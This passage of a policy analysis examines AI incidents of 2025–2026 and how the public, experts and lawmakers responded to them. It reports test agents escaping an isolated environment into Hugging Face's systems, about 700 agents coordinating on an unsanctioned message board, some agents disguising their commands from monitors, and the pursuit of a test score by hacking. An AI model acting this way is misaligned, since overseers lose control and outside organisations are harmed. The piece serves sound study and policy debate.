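Leaders would also have to believe the warning. Physicists could explain fairly precisely what an atomic bomb would do, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. People may come to understand the risks without a disaster, as they read about smaller incidents or lose their jobs to AI, but this might happen too slowly.

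#### Preparing for a disaster

*Preparing for a warning shot* takes a position between these two, arguing that an accident could lead to good or bad policy, so people should work out their proposals and commitments now, before panic and self-interest distort them. A government that has seen an AI system fail also has to take less on trust than one asked to act on a forecast.

Someone can agree with Elmore that most warning shots would fail and still think it worth preparing for one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that an accident opens a window for policy change in the next few years, and that preparation would raise the chance of a good response from 10% to 30%. Preparation would then add 8 percentage points to the overall chance of good policy, even though an accident would still lead to a bad response more often than not.

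Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments draft short treaties that countries can adopt separately, agree in advance on which AI risks are unacceptable, and define the conditions that would trigger emergency powers. Governments could also give their AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis and practise shutting down a dangerous model. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* argues that individuals should also have detailed plans for the moment when AI policy suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world.

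One objection to preparing for a warning shot is that people may become too eager to find one, and could exaggerate a weak incident or even stage one. *The AI Safety community* describes a dilemma between campaigning after every minor incident, which risks crying wolf, and waiting for a major one, which may come too late. Campaigners could reduce this risk by saying beforehand which incidents would not justify their proposals.

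The Iraq war suggests a more serious objection to preparing proposals in advance. Those who wanted to remove Saddam Hussein had a plan ready, and it gave a frightened government a decisive response to the wrong problem. Advocates of AI rules could make the same mistake. Licensing the training of large models might be sensible, for example, but it would be a poor response to an accident in which a hospital misused a small one. A useful plan therefore has to include a way to find out what caused the accident, and its supporters have to be willing to set it aside if it doesn't address that cause.

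## How the public and experts interpreted the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and September 2026, the public learned of AI systems that had helped spies, broken into companies during tests and given the US military false intelligence. Most of these incidents did limited harm, so they can help show whether such incidents alarm or reassure people. The deadliest event involving AI was a missile strike on a school, and it is still unclear how much AI was to blame.

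### What happened

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The hackers chose about 30 targets and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, though its reports sometimes listed successes that had not happened. This was misuse rather than misalignment, since people had chosen the targets.

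According to Common Dreams, the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had made the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, less likely to refuse. They got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for information that would help them with the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own models were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

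METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

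On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). That spring, during the war with Iran, a US military analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved had issued a statement.

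The school strike in Minab, Iran, happened earlier, on 28 February. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* cites United Nations investigators who said 157 people were killed, about 123 of them children. Pentagon investigators reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven, an AI system that helps the US military select targets.

### How experts interpreted the Hugging Face break-in

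Experts mostly agreed about what had happened at Hugging Face but disagreed about what it meant. Soares called it a warning shot and hoped it would wake up national security officials, but he was not sure it would. If it did not, he told the Associated Press in a story carried by KIRO 7, "maybe the next incident will." Theo Bearman, a former British AI official, called it a "quintessential warning shot" and asked what more evidence anyone could need "absent a significant real-world incident". He evidently did not count the break-in as such an incident, so he was using "warning shot" much as Gwern does, to mean a failure that reveals a danger without doing great harm.

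Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, saw less reason to worry, because people have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed and the same models also help defenders. On this view, the break-in was a temporary difficulty in the development of security research.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue". She thought the system was pursuing a badly specified score on a task people had given it, and that people were mistaking this faulty reward function for autonomy. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxing (confining software so that it cannot affect anything outside).

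Others suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Thickstun pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors take reports of dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Some critics also said the outcome was unsurprising because OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test.

Several people drew lessons that suited what they already wanted. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company whose business is sharing AI models, said the incident proved that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders. A fund manager in Singapore saw it as an argument for a national AI strategy with clear rules that would make investing easier. Birkland's research on disasters would lead us to expect such reactions, though these came within days, before the event had time to become a symbol.

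### What evidence would separate these interpretations

Some of these interpretations could be true at the same time. OpenAI could benefit from the publicity even if the incident was a serious warning, and a faulty reward function could have caused the danger. Still, each interpretation implies something investigators could check.

| Interpretation | What would support it | What would weaken it |
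|---|---|---|
| Warning of worse to come | More capable models break out more often under the same conditions | More capable models respect the limits of a test more reliably |
| Growing pain | Break-ins become rarer and milder as testers gain experience | They continue despite better isolation |
| Faulty objective and weak isolation | The behaviour stops once developers correct the scoring | Models also ignore limits on tasks with quite different scoring |
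| Publicity | Outside investigators find the incident less serious than OpenAI said | Outside investigators confirm it or find it more serious |

The publicity interpretation fits the evidence worst so far. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so OpenAI neither invented the incident nor chose when it became public. METR's later findings about the message board and the 700 agents made the incident look worse. OpenAI did choose to call it "unprecedented", and Thickstun may be right about how investors heard that. But once outsiders have investigated an event, a company's reasons for describing it a certain way are a poor guide to whether it was serious.

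It is also odd to argue that the outcome was unsurprising because some safeguards were off. That would make the models look less remarkable, but it would also mean that OpenAI should have predicted the outcome and isolated the models better.

METR's finding about motive is the most useful evidence for Khlaaf's view that "rogue" is misleading. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute had given a simpler explanation in July, that the model wanted to do well on an exam and decided that hacking a company was the easiest way. Both explanations support Khlaaf's view because they describe agents pursuing a score, and neither involves hostility towards people or a wish to escape for its own sake.

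It does not refute Soares, because his argument never depended on malice. A faulty reward function is a standard cause of misalignment. Khlaaf and Soares could therefore agree on the cause and still disagree about whether developers can fix it. The break-in is little evidence about stronger systems if developers can write a score that agents have no reason to investigate or cheat. But if agents can cheat on every practical score, the same cause will remain when they are more capable.

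Weak isolation explains how the agents could reach each other and Hugging Face, but not why about 700 joined the attack and about 500 did not. Comparing the two groups could show whether joining depended on an agent's task, the messages it received, or chance. If joining depended mostly on messages, the agents were influencing each other, and testers should not count 1,200 agents as 1,200 independent chances to notice a problem. Any account of motive needs some caution, because investigators have to infer it from what agents wrote and did, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it.

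There is less evidence on the growing-pain interpretation. Anthropic's disclosures show that more than one company had the problem, but its incidents began before anyone could have learned from the Hugging Face incident, so they don't show whether testers improve with experience. Anthropic disclosed the earliest incident about three months after it happened, which shows that a company can be slow to report that its models have attacked someone.

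### How the media interpreted the military cases

The false report about the Chinese ship was a near miss, and journalists described it in both ways that near-miss researchers distinguish. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* treats it as a war that almost happened. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* agrees that the mistake could have led to a broader conflict, but calls it "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught it in time.

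Boarding the ship would very probably have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but war would have required further decisions by both governments, so the claim by one of CNN's sources that the report "almost started a war" is not quite right. Officials did stop the operation by checking the report, which is how a safeguard is supposed to work, but aircraft were already in the air. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard rules for catching them. Catching this one so late, and without a required check, depended partly on luck.

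The media treated the ship incident mainly as a lesson about chatbots. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) calls the incident a "more immediate risk" than machines becoming smarter than humans. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, called it a near miss and said the analyst had used a chatbot for something it was not designed to do. Both interpretations are reasonable, but someone who expects other AI dangers to resemble the ship incident will look for false statements that a careful official can check, and may be less prepared for an agent that breaks into a system without being asked.

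The Minab strike killed far more people than the other incidents, yet it is the hardest to interpret as an AI accident. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a report that investigators found two central failures: others missed an analyst's note, and computer systems did not exchange information. The article adds that AI is supposed to close these gaps. Lynch compared the strike to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from bad map information and involved no AI. A reader could conclude from the same investigation that the military relied on AI too much or that it needs better AI.

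The Minab strike suggests a limit to the hope that a disaster would be undeniable. Nobody disputes that children died, but people can still disagree about what AI contributed, and they can use the deaths to argue for more AI. The strike is only one case, and an unusual one, because in war attention naturally goes to who fired the missile.

### What sceptics had said would persuade them

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked sceptics in advance what would change their minds. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with strong records on other questions. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Participants then looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates.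 Disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise the sceptics' estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

The sceptics would raise their estimate more after a demonstration that hurt nobody than after a disaster that killed 100,000 people. If independent evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, the sceptics' estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1.0%. This is a likelihood ratio of about 10, compared with about 2.5 for the disaster.

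That is a sensible way to weigh evidence if the question is what AI could eventually do. A disaster might result from misuse or an ordinary engineering failure, but if a system can copy itself and resist shutdown, one of the main reasons for thinking people will stay in control no longer holds. This also suggests that counting deaths is the wrong way to judge which incidents should persuade sceptics.

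None of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 met either condition. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and the accounts of it do not describe agents surviving an attempt to shut them down. The sceptics could therefore consistently accept everything METR found and keep their estimates low. But in the break-in, agents left a supposedly isolated environment and worked together without permission, which is closer to the second condition than anything the sceptics had seen when they answered.

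The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its sceptics were about a dozen people predicting their own reactions before any of these incidents happened. Asking them again would show whether they had changed their minds and whether their predictions were accurate.

### Polls before and after July 2026

Polls could show whether the incidents changed public opinion, but only if pollsters asked the same question before and after. Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys capture a single moment.

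The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm than good in mid-March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reports 53%, with 34% expecting more good than harm.

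The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September sample was about the same size, the margin on the difference between the two polls is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The incidents may have had a small effect, but alarm did not surge as it did in March 2020, when worry about the coronavirus rose by 24 points in a month in Gallup's polls.

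The question is not ideal for this purpose, because someone could find the Hugging Face break-in frightening and still think that AI will mostly help them write emails. YouGov has asked Americans a more relevant question since 2023, which is how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 43% of 1,989 adults in a YouGov (2023) poll that November. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, from MarketingProfs, reports that the figure was 36% of 1,110 adults by the end of 2024.

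Concern had risen again among some groups by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the proportion who were concerned went from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Because the comparison covers three years, it does not show how much of the increase among liberals came after July.

People can also interpret the wording in two ways. Some may say they are very concerned because they think extinction is likely, while others may think it very unlikely but be very concerned by the thought of it. An incident could make someone in the second group think extinction twice as likely without changing their answer.

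The other polls used different questions. The table lists the most relevant polls by date, along with the two events that people most often credit with changing opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Who answered | Question or event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | 1,397 adults | More harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% |
| 9–11 May | US adults | AI development is moving too fast | 71% |
| 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
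| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its models' role at Hugging Face | |
| 8 September | | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk that it will | 37% |
| Published 30 September | US adults | More harm than good in day-to-day life | 53% |
| Published 30 September | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

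The 27%, 37% and 73% in the last column measure different views, so they don't show a rise. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim than being somewhat concerned that AI could threaten survival. The 37% comes from a Public First poll for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and only 17% chose "almost certainly". A further 26% saw a moderate risk.

The May and June polls show how much concern already existed. In May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and Independents said AI was moving too fast. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a June poll in which only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not give it that priority. These voters already think AI is dangerous, so an incident would have to make them treat the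 danger as urgent. Asking them again about their two most important issues would be a good test of whether it had.

#### Party differences

Americans divide by party more on some questions about AI than on others. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September, reports that views did not closely follow partisanship. In the Public First poll, 17% of respondents on the left and the same share on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% on the left wanted a pause in development, compared with 44% on the right.

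The most extreme fear is about equally common on the left and the right, but the left is more likely to call the risks very serious and to want a pause. This partisan gap is narrower than the one that opened over COVID-19 in March 2020. It could widen if one party makes AI safety a signature issue.

### Separating the break-in from jobs, data centres and Coxon

Public opinion of AI had been getting worse before July for reasons unrelated to break-ins, including concern about jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the proportion of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey of 22–28 June, also connects young people's wariness to jobs. In another survey, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the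 proportion who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40%. Semafor reported this on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the pollsters had probably finished most of their interviews before the disclosure.

Data centres were another reason. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of respondents opposed one in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites three organisations that date the turn in public opinion to February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and YouGov both found at least 71% opposed to a local data centre.

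Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after only four months there, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post appeared on screens far more often than the other two, though views don't measure how many people read or believed a post.

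Coxon's argument was not new, so something else must explain the reaction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had also made the audience more receptive. Another possible explanation he considers is an availability cascade, an idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they hear it repeated, and then repeat it themselves, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 142 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

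The Hugging Face break-in probably helped too. Axios describes Washington as already "rattled" by it when Coxon resigned, and members of both parties responded within two days. But much else had changed between Sharma's post and Coxon's, including the models themselves and public opinion of data centres, so comparing the two posts cannot show how much the break-in mattered.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg counts the letter among earlier warnings that did not produce a comparable political response. Coxon's resignation did no harm and provided little new evidence about AI, yet it seems to have had more immediate political effect than the break-in, which provided a lot. One possible reason is that the resignation was easier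 to understand. Coxon told people directly what he thought they should fear, whereas they had to work out what the break-in meant, often from experts who disagreed.

All the September polls in the table came after his resignation and after Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for slower development, so they cannot separate the effects of these events from the effect of the break-in. That would require a poll from the seven weeks between 21 July and 8 September that repeated an earlier question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could have provided the baseline. It asked a set of core questions of 1,330 adults in February and March and again of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so a third round in August would have measured the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in almost on its own.

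### Whether people treated current systems as the worst case

The polls give little sign that most Americans saw current systems as the worst case. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People who thought the summer's incidents were about as bad as AI could get would have less reason to give either answer, though some may have wanted the standards because they were worried about jobs or misuse.

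People were more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News found the same order. These results followed two months of news about agents that had acted without instructions, but they don't show that the incidents reassured anyone, because someone can be very worried about autonomous agents and still think misuse is more likely, especially after Anthropic's report on espionage. Without answers to the same question from before July, nobody can tell whether 33% was an increase.

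The experts who played down the Hugging Face break-in also avoided the worst-case mistake of treating the harm from a single incident as the most that AI could do. Thickstun's argument relied on defences improving along with attacks, and Khlaaf blamed the way OpenAI had set up the task. Their reasons might still turn out to be wrong.

People who didn't follow the incidents closely are more likely to make this mistake. Axios contrasts AI researchers, who watch unreleased models improve, with most people, who find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine. This is a general description, and Axios cites no survey to support it. Someone whose main experience of AI is a chatbot that makes harmless errors may find it hard to believe that later systems could be catastrophic.

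The available results also do not show how many Americans had heard of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas AP-NORC had measured awareness of the coronavirus by mid-February 2020. All of the results are from the United States. The latest are from September, so they cannot show whether concern lasted into the autumn.

Researchers could test the worst-case inference by giving a random half of participants a short, neutral account of the break-in, then asking everyone how much harm AI could do today and in two years. If people treat current systems as the worst case, those who read the account should give lower estimates for two years' time than those who did not. If the break-in has high signal value, those who read about it should give higher estimates. Some of the accounts could also mention that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, to test whether that detail reassures people.

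## What lawmakers and companies did after the 2026 incidents

Two members of Congress introduced a bill within two days of learning that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. The American response so far consists mostly of proposed laws, a Senate investigation, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology executives, and security repairs at OpenAI. Some of these efforts began before the break-in.

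| Date | Step | Type | Did its backers cite an incident? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Executive order on vetting advanced models before release | Executive order | No, it came before the break-in | Signed |
| June 2026 | Draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act | Proposed law | No, it came before the break-in | One sponsor is rewriting the bill |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law | Yes, the break-in | In a House committee |
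| 9 September | Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Investigation | Yes, the break-in | OpenAI's answers were due on 1 October |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed law | Its sponsor said AI was escaping its makers' control | Not passed |
| 20 September | OpenAI's pause in training | Voluntary | Yes, a later escape | Ended on 1 October |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary | Not a particular one | Signed |
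| November | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Informal group of lawmakers | It plans to respond to future ones | Formed |
| 2027 | British push for a G20 agreement on AI safety | Proposed agreement | Not a particular one | Planned |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), one of its two main provisions would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The other would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the bill was a direct response to the incident, but Lieu also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos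 and Fable models, so he may have been thinking about such a bill already.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. The government could step in if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by having the company disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, and defying an emergency order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

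Most of these triggers do not require anyone to be hurt. This is good, because a system that resists being shut down is worrying even if it is too weak to do damage. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study also gave a finding of such resistance more weight than a deadly disaster.

However, the bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test, and OpenAI said the activity came mainly from an internal research model it did not intend to release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

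One reason to exempt tests is that testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose and should not have to tell the government every time they succeed. But the exemption could end as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test. Without a change like this, the bill's 15-day reporting requirement might not apply to Anthropic's three break-ins either, because they also happened during tests.

The House bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee. On 9 November, Lieu said Congress could pass it before the newly elected members take office in January. Nine days later, House Democrats chose him to chair their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

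In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to quickly pass the Senate's own version of a kill-switch bill, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, according to Mark (2026), in *AI kill switch bill is dead*. That title goes too far, because the House bill is separate and one senator's objection does not show how the rest would have voted. Still, few people had expected a law before the November elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of three AI bills to move. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the elections as essentially gone.

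### Senator Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the break-in, citing "new, disturbing evidence". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that his letter relied on METR's investigation, published two weeks earlier.

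METR's investigation was fairly narrow. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that an agent had disguised which commands it ran. METR described this as small-scale, though it resembles the concealment that the AI Kill Switch Act lists as a reason to intervene.

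Hawley's most serious accusation is that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour, so its findings neither confirm nor refute this. Hawley also complained that the investigators could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. These gaps are a good reason to investigate further, whether or not the accusation is true.

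Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen also cited the break-in when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models. According to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the incident was a warning about the risks that increasingly capable AI could bring.

Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Democrats may well continue this work, since they and outside groups have said they want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

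### Which steps the break-in explains

The AI Kill Switch Act and Hawley's investigation are the clearest responses to the break-in, because their backers cited it as their reason. Other steps have causes that are older or harder to separate.

In June, before the break-in, Trump signed an executive order that set up a way for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before public release. KIRO 7 links the order to worries about cybersecurity. But this vetting might not have caught the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

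Work on the FRONTIER Act also began before OpenAI's disclosure, though its sponsors seem to have introduced the bill afterward. The bill, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require independent audits and reports of AI incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, while Broadband Breakfast says it grew out of a June draft with a different name. The second account fits the bill numbers better, because the House numbers bills in order and the FRONTIER Act (number 9925) comes after the AI Kill Switch Act of 23 July (number 9917).

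Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic makes it harder to tell what prompted lawmakers' responses in September. AP thought they were responding partly to him. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies that week of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and that even Ted Cruz, a Republican who strongly favours competing with China on AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Hawley sent his six-page letter about METR's findings one day after the resignation. He had probably started work on it before then, but the resignation may have made it more newsworthy.

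Congress has also paid attention to AI before without passing much legislation. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but AP says Congress has done little to follow up. Strong statements in September 2026 are therefore weak evidence that Congress will pass new laws.

### OpenAI's pause and repairs

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet without permission. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October.

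OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some in software that other companies use. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and reported the others to the software's developers. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring about the agents OpenAI tested, but more capable agents may be able to exploit more difficult routes.

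Outside evidence that the repairs worked is also limited. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

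By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That total makes it harder to treat the Hugging Face break-in as an isolated accident, though it doesn't measure how serious each case was.

An 11-day pause gave OpenAI time for repairs but governments very little time to prepare. At the four-month doubling rate, AI time horizons grow by about 6% in 11 days. The employees who signed the July letter, and Anthropic's chief executive in September, had instead called for slowing AI development so that safety work and government could keep up.

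OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also said the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI wants the rules to include testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports. Rules based on capability could become stricter as models improve, but a single national standard could also help OpenAI if it replaced stricter state laws.

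### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits but leaves room for later regulation. AP connects it with the autumn debate about the speed of AI development rather than with one incident.

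Voluntary inspection has worked well in at least one dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and let companies compare their performance. *When have warning shots led to international*, a post on past disasters and treaties, says the institute was so effective that it became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. An AI accord could develop similarly if its auditors get enough access. But the nuclear companies also had a government regulator with legal powers, and its rules became stricter after the accident. The institute's success is therefore weak evidence that AI companies can do without a regulator.

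### The case against new rules

Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry. AP reports that he sees AI as critical to global competition and to the American stock market, and that he and several of his allies say AI development must keep accelerating. Some supporters of new rules also want AI progress to continue. When Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, he said AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should."

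Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argued against the act in more detail in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He described the break-in as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". He doubted that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough and feared that the law would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet without trying to do better.

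The timeline of the break-in supports his doubt about speed. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before anyone could have told officials which company should receive a shutdown order. Such an order is more useful against a system that keeps misbehaving after someone has identified it. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards for about two months before the attack, so earlier detection might have helped more than a faster order.

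His worry about a false baseline is less convincing for this bill. It would require a company to be able to shut its system down but would not specify how to make the system safe, so the company would still have reasons to do more. *Reason* compares the bill with the years of approvals and paperwork that it blames for holding back commercial drones in the United States. That comparison would fit a licensing law better, because the AI Kill Switch Act would not make companies wait for approval before releasing a model.

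### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override a Trump veto of an AI bill. If every member voted and all the Democrats supported the override, they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

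The elections showed that voters care about AI, but not necessarily about AI accidents. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll asked about the two together, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Someone who voted against a data centre because of electricity prices may have no view on whether AI agents need tighter controls.

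Members of both parties have proposed safety standards, regular independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, but AP found no clear agreement on which ideas a final law should include. They also disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new requirements in the areas it covers. In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

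House members also disagree about who should be in charge of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, did not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

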